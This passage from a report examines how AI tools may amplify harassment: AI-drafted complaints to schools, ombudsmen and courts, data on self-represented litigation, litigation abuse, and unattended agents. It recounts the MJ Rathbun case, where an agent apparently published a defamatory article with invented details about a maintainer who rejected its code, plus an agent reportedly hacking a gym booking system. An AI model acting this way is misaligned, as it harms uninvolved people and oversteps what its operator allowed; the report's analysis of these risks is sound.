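
### Employers, licensing boards and child protection

A private employer usually has no duty to answer a stranger, but few would ignore a claim that an employee abuses children. The employer may suspend the employee while it investigates, so a false claim can harm the employee before anyone has checked it. In the Tuck case, the FBI alleges that Grok wrote such a complaint.

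A complaint to a licensing board threatens more than the accused's current job, since a nurse or lawyer who loses a licence can't work for anyone else in the profession. The accused usually has to respond in writing, and a complaint with fifteen allegations needs fifteen responses. An LLM can easily turn one grievance into fifteen allegations and cite a rule number for each, whether or not it describes the rule correctly.

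Child protection is different because the wording of a report matters less. An agency can't safely discard a report that a child is in danger, even an anonymous one, and a social worker's visit frightens a family whatever the outcome. A two-sentence phone call may be enough to cause that visit, so an LLM saves the caller almost no effort. It would help more once the agency has dismissed four reports and the accuser needs a new, plausible story for a fifth.

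The evidence on AI and social services concerns complaints about the services themselves. Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf, a Welsh council, noticed more complaints to its adult and children's services that were probably written with AI. A parent's objection to a social worker's decision is quite different from a harasser's false report of abuse.

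### Requests for information

A harasser can use information requests to create a lot of work for an organisation without accusing anybody. Freedom of information requests are for documents from public bodies, and subject access requests are for the personal data an organisation holds about the person asking. In Britain, both are usually free, and the recipient must respond by a legal deadline.

A harasser can use a subject access request to ask an organisation for every email that mentions them, though not for somebody else's file. Staff then have to search their mailboxes and black out other people's details before replying. A one-sentence request can therefore create days of work, and a harasser hardly needs an LLM to write it. An LLM is more useful afterwards, for disputing what the organisation left out.

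ASCL (2026), a British association of school leaders, surveyed 1,759 members, and 73% said parents had used subject access requests in a challenging or excessive way in the past year. ASCL didn't ask whether AI wrote the requests. Foley told Tes that his schools' head office receives AI-written requests of both kinds.

### False reports to platforms

On a social network, a harasser may report the target to get their account removed. Most reporting forms are a menu and a few clicks, so an LLM has little to write. Sending hundreds of reports takes hundreds of accounts, as with reviews. If moderators judge the post rather than count the reports, 500 reports about a harmless photograph should achieve no more than one. But if the platform hides heavily reported posts until someone checks them, the reports would still silence the target for a while.

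Copyright notices suit a lone harasser better, because one notice from one person can be enough to get material removed. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform avoids liability for users' material if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice, so it has good reason to act before checking the claim. An LLM can write a notice in the required legal form in seconds.

The user can send a counter-notice, and the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. But a counter-notice must include the user's name, address and telephone number, and the platform passes a copy to the complainant. A pseudonymous critic who contests a false notice therefore gives the harasser the details that the deanonymization agents described earlier try to find. The act makes people liable for knowingly false notices, but this is little help against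 someone who gave a false name. How often lone harassers use AI to send false notices is unknown.

### Agentic flooding of government services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) present the broadest collection of evidence on AI-assisted complaints and claims in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They use "agentic flooding" to mean that AI agents substantially strain a government service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so their definition of an agent is broader than the one used so far in this report.

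Their software searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries and proposed 2,288 services to investigate. A service had to meet three criteria to enter the dataset:

- AI could plausibly make requests to it cheaper, by a specific mechanism such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this mechanism.
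- A government body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

A person reviewed each case before it was included. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria, and the requirement that someone had publicly blamed AI excluded the most candidates. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases.

| What changed | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or more complex requests only | 34 | 40% |
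| More requests, and longer or more complex ones | 42 | 50% |
| More requests only | 8 | 10% |

60% of cases involved more requests, and 90% involved longer or more complex ones. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. The gap between the two percentages may exist partly because officials can recognise an LLM's style in a long letter but can't tell whether an LLM filled in an extra form with six short answers.

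In 87% of cases, an LLM wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. That matches the middle row of the earlier handling-time table, in which the recipient spent about eight hours for every hour the sender spent.

Most of the people behind these surges were acting in good faith. Some were dishonest, such as Brazilians who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A few cases involved organised hostile campaigns, which sent masses of information requests or challenged other people's right to vote. None of these cases involved a lone harasser. Schmitz and colleagues come closest, predicting that AI could make vexatious litigants much more common. So far, the effort of filing has kept such people rare enough for courts to deal with one at a time.

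Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study's design can't support a causal claim. Every case is in the dataset because somebody blamed AI, so the number of cases can't show whether AI was responsible. Only 25 have figures for demand over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues reply that a sceptic would have to explain why so many officials in different countries and services made the same mistake. That point is fair but not decisive, because officials read the same news, and AI is a more comfortable explanation for a backlog than poor service.

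The strain has been moderate so far, and more than half of the governments involved have responded, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI.

### British ombudsmen and councils

An ombudsman looks into complaints that a public body has failed to settle. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 27,625 complaints about councils and care services in 2025-26, according to its *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*. That was nearly 6,900 more than the year before, a 33% increase, and followed a 16% rise in the previous year.

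The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, blames the rise in complaints on a growing gap between what residents expect from councils and what they get. Her announcement does not mention AI. Complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65% and those about housing by 46%. Everyone has access to the same chatbots, so AI alone would not explain why complaints about some subjects grew much faster than others.

Lone harassers probably account for very little of the increase. Someone who sent 100 complaints in a year would account for 0.4% of the total, and it would take 69 such people to produce the extra 6,900. But one person who sent 100 complaints about a single housing officer could still make that officer's job impossible while barely changing the national figures.

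The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) attributes rising demand across the UK to pressure on public services, greater awareness of ombudsmen, and complainants' use of AI. The schemes for which it has figures upheld between 71% and 86% of complaints in 2024-25, which suggests that many complainants had a real grievance. But ombudsmen reject many complaints at an early stage. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services* reports that the local government ombudsman decided 22,006 complaints in 2025-26 and investigated 4,335, or about one in five. Ombudsmen could therefore reject a flood of weak complaints at the first stage, leaving the share upheld almost unchanged.

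For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend. He calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial and anecdotal, but he would be surprised if AI had played no part, because people do more of something once it becomes easier.

The timing of some complaints is better evidence. Rebecca Hilsenrath, chief executive of the health and parliamentary ombudsman, told MPs in March 2026 that when her office rejects a complaint, the caseworker will get "a 20-page challenge half an hour later". These challenges are often completely misplaced and cite irrelevant laws, according to the transcript (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The work and performance of the PHSO*, 2026). At 400 words a page, a fast typist would need about 100 minutes just to copy out 20 pages. Unless the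 complainant had prepared the challenge in advance, software must have written most of it.

This speed could help a harasser a great deal. Staff used to get a break after rejecting a complaint, while the complainant wrote a reply. Now the complainant can answer each decision with another document the same afternoon, and a caseworker has to read it before concluding that it contains nothing new.

Newport City Council in Wales is also seeing a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing", according to *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026).

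### Schools

School leaders give the most detailed accounts of how much work complaints take to handle. In Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*, a head in Norwich describes a four-page formal complaint that accused her school of breaching human rights because a teacher had put gym tape over a child's verruca. She spent hours on it and found nothing of substance. A deputy head in Kent received 58 pages about exams and couldn't work out what the parent wanted. The article cites a poll in which 61% of heads had noticed the use of AI in complaints.

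AI can make complaints longer without increasing their number. Claire Pannell of Anthem Schools Trust, which runs 16 schools, told Tes that the trust's total hadn't risen, although a much larger share of complaints was clearly AI-written and each took longer to handle. They often cited irrelevant laws. In a spring 2026 survey by the law firm Browne Jacobson (2026), 89% of school leaders who had received AI-generated complaints found them longer and more complex, and 63% said parents were less willing to talk once AI had drafted the complaint. The firm advises schools on complaints, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figures are consistent with what headteachers say elsewhere.

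American schools reported much less of this. In an Education Week survey (2025), 6% of educators were certain that a parent or student had used AI to write a complaint to or about them, and another 10% suspected it. Three-quarters knew of no such case. Among school district leaders, who presumably see more formal complaints than teachers do, 19% were certain. Part of the gap between the countries may therefore come from who answered the surveys.

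Nearly all the leaders who spoke to Schools Week said they had not upheld the AI-generated complaints. But a parent can be wrong without being malicious, and most of these parents seem to have written about a single incident involving their own child. A school would have to look at how often someone complains, and about whom, to tell such a parent from a harasser.

### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

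Courts keep better records than complaints offices. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People who represented themselves (pro se litigants) accounted for about 11% of cases from 2005 to 2022. Their share rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

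Nearly all the growth came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. It was concentrated in disputes where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases, and almost absent from fields such as patents. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, across about 2.8 million filings. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), self-represented litigants had filed another 29,323 suits in 2026 by May.

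Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the court's record of each motion, response, order and hearing. For cases filed in the second quarter of 2025, self-represented litigation produced 158% more entries per court in the first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose by only 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and the rest of the increase came from about 87% more cases per court (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). In cases with lawyers on both sides, entries per case also rose, by 23%.

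*AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that federal judges have called the trend an "existential threat" to the judiciary. Yet self-represented cases took no longer to finish than before the pandemic. Either judges and clerks are working harder, or many of the extra entries need little attention.

Shah and Levy checked whether litigants were using AI by running a commercial detector on 200 complaints per year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 as AI-written, and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers and too few by people representing themselves, so the true share among self-represented litigants may be higher.

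Shah and Levy acknowledge that these findings are descriptive. Everyone got access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there was no comparison group without AI.

Their most relevant result for lone harassers appears only in their plans for future work. They checked whether people who already represented themselves were now filing more cases each, and found an increase that was small compared with the arrival of new litigants. They haven't yet published this analysis, and because their records contained only last names, they couldn't reliably distinguish people who shared one. Counting cases would also miss someone who files fifty motions in a single lawsuit. Still, most of the surge seems to come from people who had not represented themselves in court before.

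### The access-to-justice reply

Many of those newcomers may have had good reason to sue. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy treat people without lawyers as a burden, when AI is the only legal help those people can afford. Someone who can't pay a $2,000 credit card bill can't afford a lawyer to dispute it. If a chatbot explains the rules and drafts the complaint, a person with a valid claim no longer has to give up, and the courts get busier with cases they exist to hear.

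The reply also gives reasons to doubt that AI caused the increase. Filings by people with and without lawyers began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. After the 2008 financial crisis, self-represented filings rose by 42% in four years, and their share went from 10% to 14%. In 2025 the federal government withdrew from much of its own enforcement. The consumer finance regulator dropped or weakened 42 actions, and the Justice Department froze new civil rights cases, which left people to sue for themselves.

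The retreat from enforcement fits the kinds of case that grew, but it can't explain the jump in 2024. Debt fits less well, because people who fall behind on payments mostly get sued, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship can produce plaintiffs too, such as homeowners who challenge a foreclosure. The rise after 2008 is harder to dismiss, because it was about two-thirds the size of the recent one and happened without AI.

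As the reply points out, AI detectors make mistakes, and the one used here had not been benchmarked on legal text. However, Shah and Levy's own test on old complaints produced one false alarm in 800, which removes much of that worry. If people reword AI text to make it less recognisable, the detector will miss some of it, and the 18% figure would be too low.

The results of the cases are the best evidence that the newcomers are not mostly cranks. These are the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days:

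| Outcome | Before AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A rise in dismissals partly offset the fall in losses that the reply emphasises, so the share of cases that ended badly for the litigant fell only from 79% to 76%. Still, results did not get worse, as they should have if AI mainly helped people bring hopeless cases. Quarterly settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900, while quarterly dismissals rose by about 1,300. Courts therefore handled between two and three extra dismissals for each extra settlement, about the same ratio as before.

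People in British institutions make the same argument about their own complainants. In the answer where she described the 20-page challenges, Hilsenrath also told MPs that easier access to complaints and to justice is "a good thing". Carolyn Ellis-Gage, who runs a special school in Norwich, told Schools Week that AI had been "quite enabling" for parents, many of whom have very low literacy. She said their concerns were no less worthy because they had needed help to express them. Rosenbaum suggests that people who are less proficient in English may benefit similarly.

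An institution that treated AI writing as a sign of bad faith would therefore turn away the people who need the help most. It would also miss harassers who write without AI, as some very persistent ones do.

### Heavy filers and what judges ordered

In a Canadian case, a persistent litigant named Munchang Choi used AI. Choi, a former marine surveyor, brought complaints and court actions over alleged bullying before he lost his job, according to Tri-City News' *Judge sanctions B.C. litigant for AI hallucination in court filing*. Canadian Lawyer reports that he also made unsuccessful complaints against the lawyers for the opposing company, Lloyd's Register Canada, and repeatedly filed documents that broke the court's rules.

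In March 2025 Choi filed a motion record, a bundle of documents supporting a request to the judge. According to an order from Canada's Federal Court (2025), an associate judge told him to produce a copy of one decision cited in the record and to account for any use of AI. In July, Justice Simon Fothergill had the record removed from the court file because it appeared to contain cases that AI had invented, and ordered Choi to pay $500 in costs. The federal labour board had already admonished him for the same thing.

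The court went further in April 2026 and declared Choi a vexatious litigant. Khan (2026), in *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions*, reports that he can no longer start or continue proceedings without the court's permission. The AI-tainted filings were one of several grounds. Neither report gives the number of his documents that AI wrote, so it is unclear from them whether he would have filed fewer without it.

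Adriano Budri's filings in Texas are a useful comparison because the court's account of them doesn't mention AI. The dispute was over $179 for electrical repairs at Budri's home by a firm that later went bankrupt. *Memorandum Opinion and Order Holding Adriano Budri in Contempt of Court* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026) records that a trustee paid him in full in March 2026, partly to stop the legal fees his filings were causing. He kept filing, and submitted more than 30 pleadings between late February and the end of June. The firm's owner also photographed Budri's car near his own house. Budri said he was checking a mailing address and denied harassing anyone.

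Budri had filed just as heavily before ChatGPT. He filed at least 30 motions in a 2019 case, and more than 25 in two months in 2021, or about three a week. His 30 pleadings in 2026 average fewer than two a week, though that count excludes his replies, his appeals and anything he had permission to file. He told the court that he had a landline and a desktop computer with outdated software, so a determined person with enough time can evidently flood a court using ordinary equipment.

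In April 2026 Judge Michelle Larson barred Budri from filing anything except appeals without permission. He broke that order at least nine times. He also sent the court at least 25 requests for permission, along with emails that read like motions but that he called "alerts" or "letters". In May the judge told him to stop emailing the court's staff except to ask for permission. In July she held him in contempt and kept the filing ban in force.

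Such a ban protects the other side more than the court. The firm's lawyers no longer have to answer a motion the judge has refused to accept, but someone at the court still has to read each request for permission. Budri argued that nothing in the orders limited how many requests he could make. A litigant with an LLM could send far more requests, each with a new heading and a slightly different argument.

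### Lawsuits against former partners

Some abusers use the courts to keep control over a partner who has left, which lawyers call litigation abuse. An abuser can apply to change custody of the children, reduce maintenance, enforce visits or have the former partner punished for breaking an order, and can appeal after losing. The former partner, usually a woman, can't ignore these filings because a judge may decide the matter without her. She has to pay a lawyer or prepare the case herself, take days off work and sit in a room with her abuser. A protection order that forbids him to contact her usually won't stop him from filing.

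Judges are reluctant to block repeated family court applications because they may be justified. Children's needs change, some parents break court orders, and an abuser's first application may look like one from a worried parent. The abuse may show only in the number and timing of the applications, which may be spread across several courts that don't see one another's files.

An LLM greatly widens the gap between the harasser's effort and his former partner's legal bills. Suppose an application takes him about four hours to write without one, like the formal complaint in the speed-up table, and her lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends three hours on the response. Each application then costs her $900. With an LLM, he can prepare 19 applications in those four hours, and answering them all would cost her $17,100. Filing them all on the same day would alert any judge, but filing one a week for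 four months might not.

AI can do the paperwork for a court case, but an abuser who wants to keep the case going still has to attend the hearings, which limits how many cases he can sustain. Some abusers want the hearing, though, because it forces a woman who has blocked his number to see him.

Nobody has measured how much of this is due to AI. Shah and Levy's data don't cover American family cases, because those go to state courts. State and municipal courts handle more than 90% of the country's cases, and Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there because the rules are simpler and more people already represent themselves.

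Some family courts can act before a litigant meets the general test for vexatiousness. In England and Wales, section 91(14) of the Children Act 1989 lets a judge require a parent to get permission before making further applications about a child. The former partner then has to respond only to applications the judge allows to proceed.

The former partner can also use an LLM, and if she can't afford $900 for each response, it may be her only way to answer in time. She still has to check every case it cites, because a judge who finds an invented case may trust the rest of her evidence less.

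## Agents that run unattended

Most people who send AI-written complaints still paste in the text and press send themselves, so the complaints stop when they sleep. An agent can keep sending them unattended. Its owner gives it a goal, and a timer starts the LLM every few minutes or hours. Each time, the LLM reads its instructions and its notes from earlier sessions, checks for new messages, and acts through the tools and accounts it has. The agent stops when someone turns it off, the money for the model runs out, or a platform closes its accounts.

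Someone who harasses for three hours every evening spends 21 hours a week on it, while an agent can run for all 168. The limits on accounts and daily posts still apply, so an agent that reaches them early in the day can't post more by running for the rest of it.

An agent's ability to reply may matter more than the number of hours it can run, because victims and officials don't write back at times that suit the harasser. If a harasser is pursuing five people who each send six messages a day, and each message takes five minutes to read and answer, replying takes two and a half hours, scattered across the day and night. An agent can answer all five people within minutes, even if the harasser doesn't know they have written.

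### The MJ Rathbun case

The attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 is the best-documented example of an agent attacking someone while its owner was apparently away. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs with about 130 million downloads a month. AI-written submissions had become a burden on the maintainers, so they required any new code to involve a human who understood it.

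On 10 February, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change on the code-hosting site GitHub to make the library slightly faster. It proposed replacing a slow operation in a few places where the swap was safe (crabby-rathbun, 2026). According to the agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the replacement cut the time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

Shambaugh closed the request because he had set the task aside for new programmers to learn on. He had spent longer writing up the problem than fixing it would have taken. He adds that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

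The agent then went through Shambaugh's contributions to matplotlib and found at least seven accepted speed improvements, including one with a smaller gain than the agent's own. It also searched the internet for personal information about him. It used this research to write an article of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity, partly based on invented details. It published the article on its own website and posted a link under the rejected code.

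According to the log, all this took about two hours from the submission of the code. The log ends with a list of next steps, including watching for Shambaugh's response and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers. This kind of follow-up took a lot of attention in the Toronto campaign.

The agent later apologised in the GitHub discussion and in a separate post, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

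Shambaugh, with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, used the agent's public GitHub activity to reconstruct when the agent was active. It had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack 8 hours in. A person working three hours an evening would need almost three weeks to work that long. The agent's running costs are unknown, but at the $0.58 an hour in Anthropic's coding example, 59 hours would have cost about $34.

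Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He was unusually well prepared, since he had already removed his details from data brokers and could tell that the author was an AI agent, not an obsessive person who might come to his house. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its article without his account of events. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

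### The dispute over who ordered the attack

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator said they had told the agent to schedule its own work, find projects, submit code and write a blog, which they could read instead of exchanging messages with it. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

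The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator's statement includes "I did tell it what to say", but that sentence makes sense only if a "not" is missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh for any personal harm the experiment had caused.

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, not stand down and champion free speech, but also not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared.

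Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked without an order | 75% | It researched and wrote too fast for a person working by hand, the personality file encouraged confrontation, and it apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, could have sent instructions at any time and may have made up the story |
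| A person posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and people were posing as agents on Moltbook |

The evidence against the last explanation is strong, but most of it doesn't show which of the first two is right. An agent given a one-line order to hit back will research and write as quickly as one that isn't, and 59 hours of continuous activity shows only that the software was running. The personality file would help settle this, but it came from the operator. A matching copy appeared on the agent's own blog, but the operator could post there too. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself but pointed out that its owner could also easily prompt it to. An unordered attack is probably still the better guess, mainly because of the apology, but 75% is a personal estimate based on one case.

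Agents had already bothered people without anyone intending harm. Willison recalls that in December 2025, agents in a project called AI Village sent prominent open-source programmers time-wasting "acts of kindness". The messages were unwanted, but they damaged nobody's reputation.

### Responsibility with and without an order

If the operator ordered the attack, they used a new tool to harass Shambaugh and are as responsible as if they had typed the article. If they did not order it, they were not a lone harasser, and they had no known grudge against Shambaugh. They had still given software the means to publish, told it to answer people without asking the operator first, and not read what it wrote.

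The operator became more responsible once the agent reported the angry reaction. The operator told it only to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. Regardless of what happened in the first two hours, the operator chose to leave the article up after that.

Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, because if an agent can do this by accident, somebody can easily make one do it on purpose. That is a good argument about what agents can do, but prosecutors would care a great deal about intent. After AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported that some legal experts thought criminal cases would face an extremely high burden without evidence that anyone designed the models to hack. Jack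 Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending an injury but knowing one could happen.

Mike Masnick (2026), of the technology site Techdirt, covers an August 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court treated a person, not the agent, as the one "accessing" a computer under federal hacking law. It is difficult to work out which person that is. Neither report concerns harassment, but the same problem would arise in a harassment case. A harasser could give an agent a quarrelsome personality, point it towards somebody it was likely to quarrel with, and later blame the software.

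### Romance scams and several chats at once

One attack can't show how many people a single operator could handle. The nearest evidence comes from romance-baiting scams, in which workers build a relationship with someone by text over weeks and then push a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, using trafficked workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them survivors of forced labour. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled the text conversations that come before the request for money.

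The researchers asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a draft reply, or used ChatGPT to translate and polish their own text. Fewer than 35% described more advanced trials, including small tests in which one worker used an LLM to answer several victims at once. The study does not report how many more victims a worker could handle this way. Workers in these compounds already handled dozens of conversations without AI, so the increase may be smaller than it sounds.

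Nobody reported an agent running the whole relationship. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models. Cheaper small models may have changed that. Managers also had senior staff make the final request for money, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an agent could build the relationships. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an agent. The agent could restart a conversation after a silence, and it went offline overnight, as scammers do. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four).

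The volunteers also trusted the agent more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. But the sample is tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners had six hours of training, while a real scammer may have months of practice. The result makes it plausible that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week without supervision, but the 46% figure shouldn't be used to estimate how often it would work on other people.

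Scammers drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts, because someone more profitable is always available, so they gain most from agents that contact more people. A stalker is fixed on one person and might instead use an agent to run several false identities around them, including a new "friend" who gets past a block. Victims can often get rid of a scammer by not replying, but silence may provoke a former partner.

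A criminal group compares the price of a model with the cost of a captive worker, while a stalker compares it with an evening of their own time. The group might reject an agent that costs a few dollars a day, but most stalkers could afford it. But an agent that befriends strangers is of no obvious use to someone who only wants to send threats, since threats don't require the victim's trust.

### Consumer agents

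Setting up OpenClaw takes some technical confidence. The personal agents sold to the public in late 2026 take much less, and they can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse, which the South Carolina businessman credits with filing his lawsuit, is one of these agents. A stalker could use one to send unwanted gifts as well as messages.

These agents are more useful to a harasser who acts openly than to one who wants to stay anonymous. An email from the user's own account carries the user's name, and a purchase leaves a payment record. The victim can also block that account. Neither being identified nor being blocked is a problem for someone who floods a council with complaints under their own name.

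OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta forbid people to use their AI products for harassment, but a company can enforce that rule only if it recognises the harassment. An agent that sends a polite email to the same woman every morning could be helping its user keep up a friendship or break a court order, and the email may not show which. An agent that would refuse to write a threat might still send that email.

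A ban on harassment also does little to prevent harm the user never asked for. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that apparently removed someone from a waiting list. Losing a place on a gym's waiting list isn't harassment, but the person who lost it may never have heard of the agent's owner.

### How few cases are known

On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still looking for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked on social media whether anyone was collecting them. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. The AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI failures, lists the Rathbun case. No later case of harassment by an unattended agent seems to have comparable public evidence.

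The shortage of known cases may mean that such attacks are rare, but victims would also have trouble recognising one. MJ Rathbun presented itself as an AI and did nearly everything on a site that keeps public, timestamped records. A harasser would have good reason to make an agent pose as a person, and someone who receives its emails can't see its other activity, such as whether it worked through the night. One anonymous commenter on Shambaugh's blog describes deleting a social media page after a stalker aimed 300 bots at it. Nobody can check that account, and the bots may have been simple scripts without an LLM.

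Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an article for actuaries whose author contacted Shambaugh, calls the attack "agentic cyberbullying" and notes that Shambaugh lost much of his privacy by going public. Someone hiding from a stalker could hardly take that risk.

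## Whether harassment per offender has risen

The cases so far show what particular people and programs did. To find out whether harassers in general now do more, researchers would need to count the messages, posts, images or complaints each offender produced before and after starting to use AI. They would also need proof that the offender used AI, a way to link all of the offender's accounts, and a comparison group of similar harassers who didn't use AI.

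Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to learn whether each harasser sends more, because the average can change when new people start. Suppose 100 harassers send 40 messages each, or 4,000 in total. Another 50 people then start because of AI, and they send 10 each. The total rises to 4,500, but the average per harasser falls from 40 to 30, even though nobody has cut back.

No single organisation is well placed to do this. Each one counts what it handles in its own work, and each sees only part of a campaign:

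| Who keeps the records | What they usually count | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Crime surveys | People who were victims in the past year | An offender's total output, or any use of AI |
| Police | Offences | The number of messages within each offence |
| Helplines and charities | Calls, chats and referrals | Victims who never ask for help |
| Social platforms | Posts removed, or views of abusive posts | One person behind several accounts |
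| AI companies | Accounts banned | What the user sent to the victim |
| Incident databases | Published cases | Cases that nobody wrote about |

A rise in reports can mean more offenders, more harassment from each one, or a larger share of victims reporting it. If the share of victims who ask a charity for help rises from 10% to 15%, its caseload grows by half even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

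### Surveys and police records

*Crime in England and Wales* (2026), a bulletin from Britain's Office for National Statistics, uses the Crime Survey for England and Wales to estimate how many people aged 16 and over experienced stalking. The estimate was 2.9% for the year to March 2025 and 3.9%, or about 1.9 million people, for the year to March 2026. The bulletin reports a statistically significant rise in repeated harassment, from 2.3% to 3.5%, but doesn't present the stalking estimates as an overall rise.

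Stalking by partners, former partners and relatives also rose significantly, according to a November 2026 ONS article on domestic abuse. ONS's best assessment is that the increase in domestic abuse as a whole was real. However, changes to the questionnaire probably affected the size of the increase, and one year is too short to establish a trend.

AI is a possible cause, but the figures fit that explanation poorly. Jess Phillips, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the level of stalking had been "relatively flat" over ten years, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). Her latest figure was for the year to March 2025, so the flat period includes more than two years in which ChatGPT was available. Economic abuse, such as taking a partner's wages, also rose significantly in the following year, and chatbots have little to do with that kind of abuse.

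All of these percentages count each victim once, so a woman who received three messages adds as much to the total as one who received 3,000. The BBC's *One in eight women assaulted, abused or stalked, ONS says* reports a similar objection from Sarah Davidge of the charity Women's Aid, who said a combined measure of domestic abuse, sexual assault and stalking ignored how many times each person was a victim. The American survey described at the start asked how often the behaviour happened, but the rounds in that table took place before ChatGPT. A new round with the same questions would be more useful here than another year of British percentages.

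Police figures are worse for this purpose. An offence of stalking or harassment requires at least two related events, so a single recorded offence can cover two messages or 2,000. Recording rules have also changed a lot. Police in England and Wales recorded 2,885 stalking offences in the year to March 2015 and 129,076 in the year to March 2024, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Experiences of stalking*. Recorded offences therefore rose 45-fold over a decade in which the survey showed no lasting increase. The latest police figure, for the year to June 2026, is 142,918.

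### Charities and helplines

Referrals to the technology-facilitated and economic abuse team at Refuge, Britain's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, rose from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns*. Refuge reports that the last three months of 2025 were the busiest quarter on record. Today's Family Lawyer's *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals* gives a total of 967 for the year to March 2026, up from 542. The two periods share nine months, so the increases overlap, but the totals imply 138 more referrals in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.

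These numbers measure demand for one specialist team, and 43% of the people in the newer total reported economic abuse. The abuse also often involves technology other than chatbots. Refuge highlights smart glasses, watches and health trackers. It gives the example of Mina, whose abuser found her emergency accommodation through accounts linked to a smartwatch she had left behind. This was terrifying for her, but he didn't have to send anything.

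Daynes writes in *Stalking Risks Are Being Fatally Ignored* that the National Stalking Helpline and its advocacy service have supported over 85,000 victims since 2010, but a running total can't show a trend.

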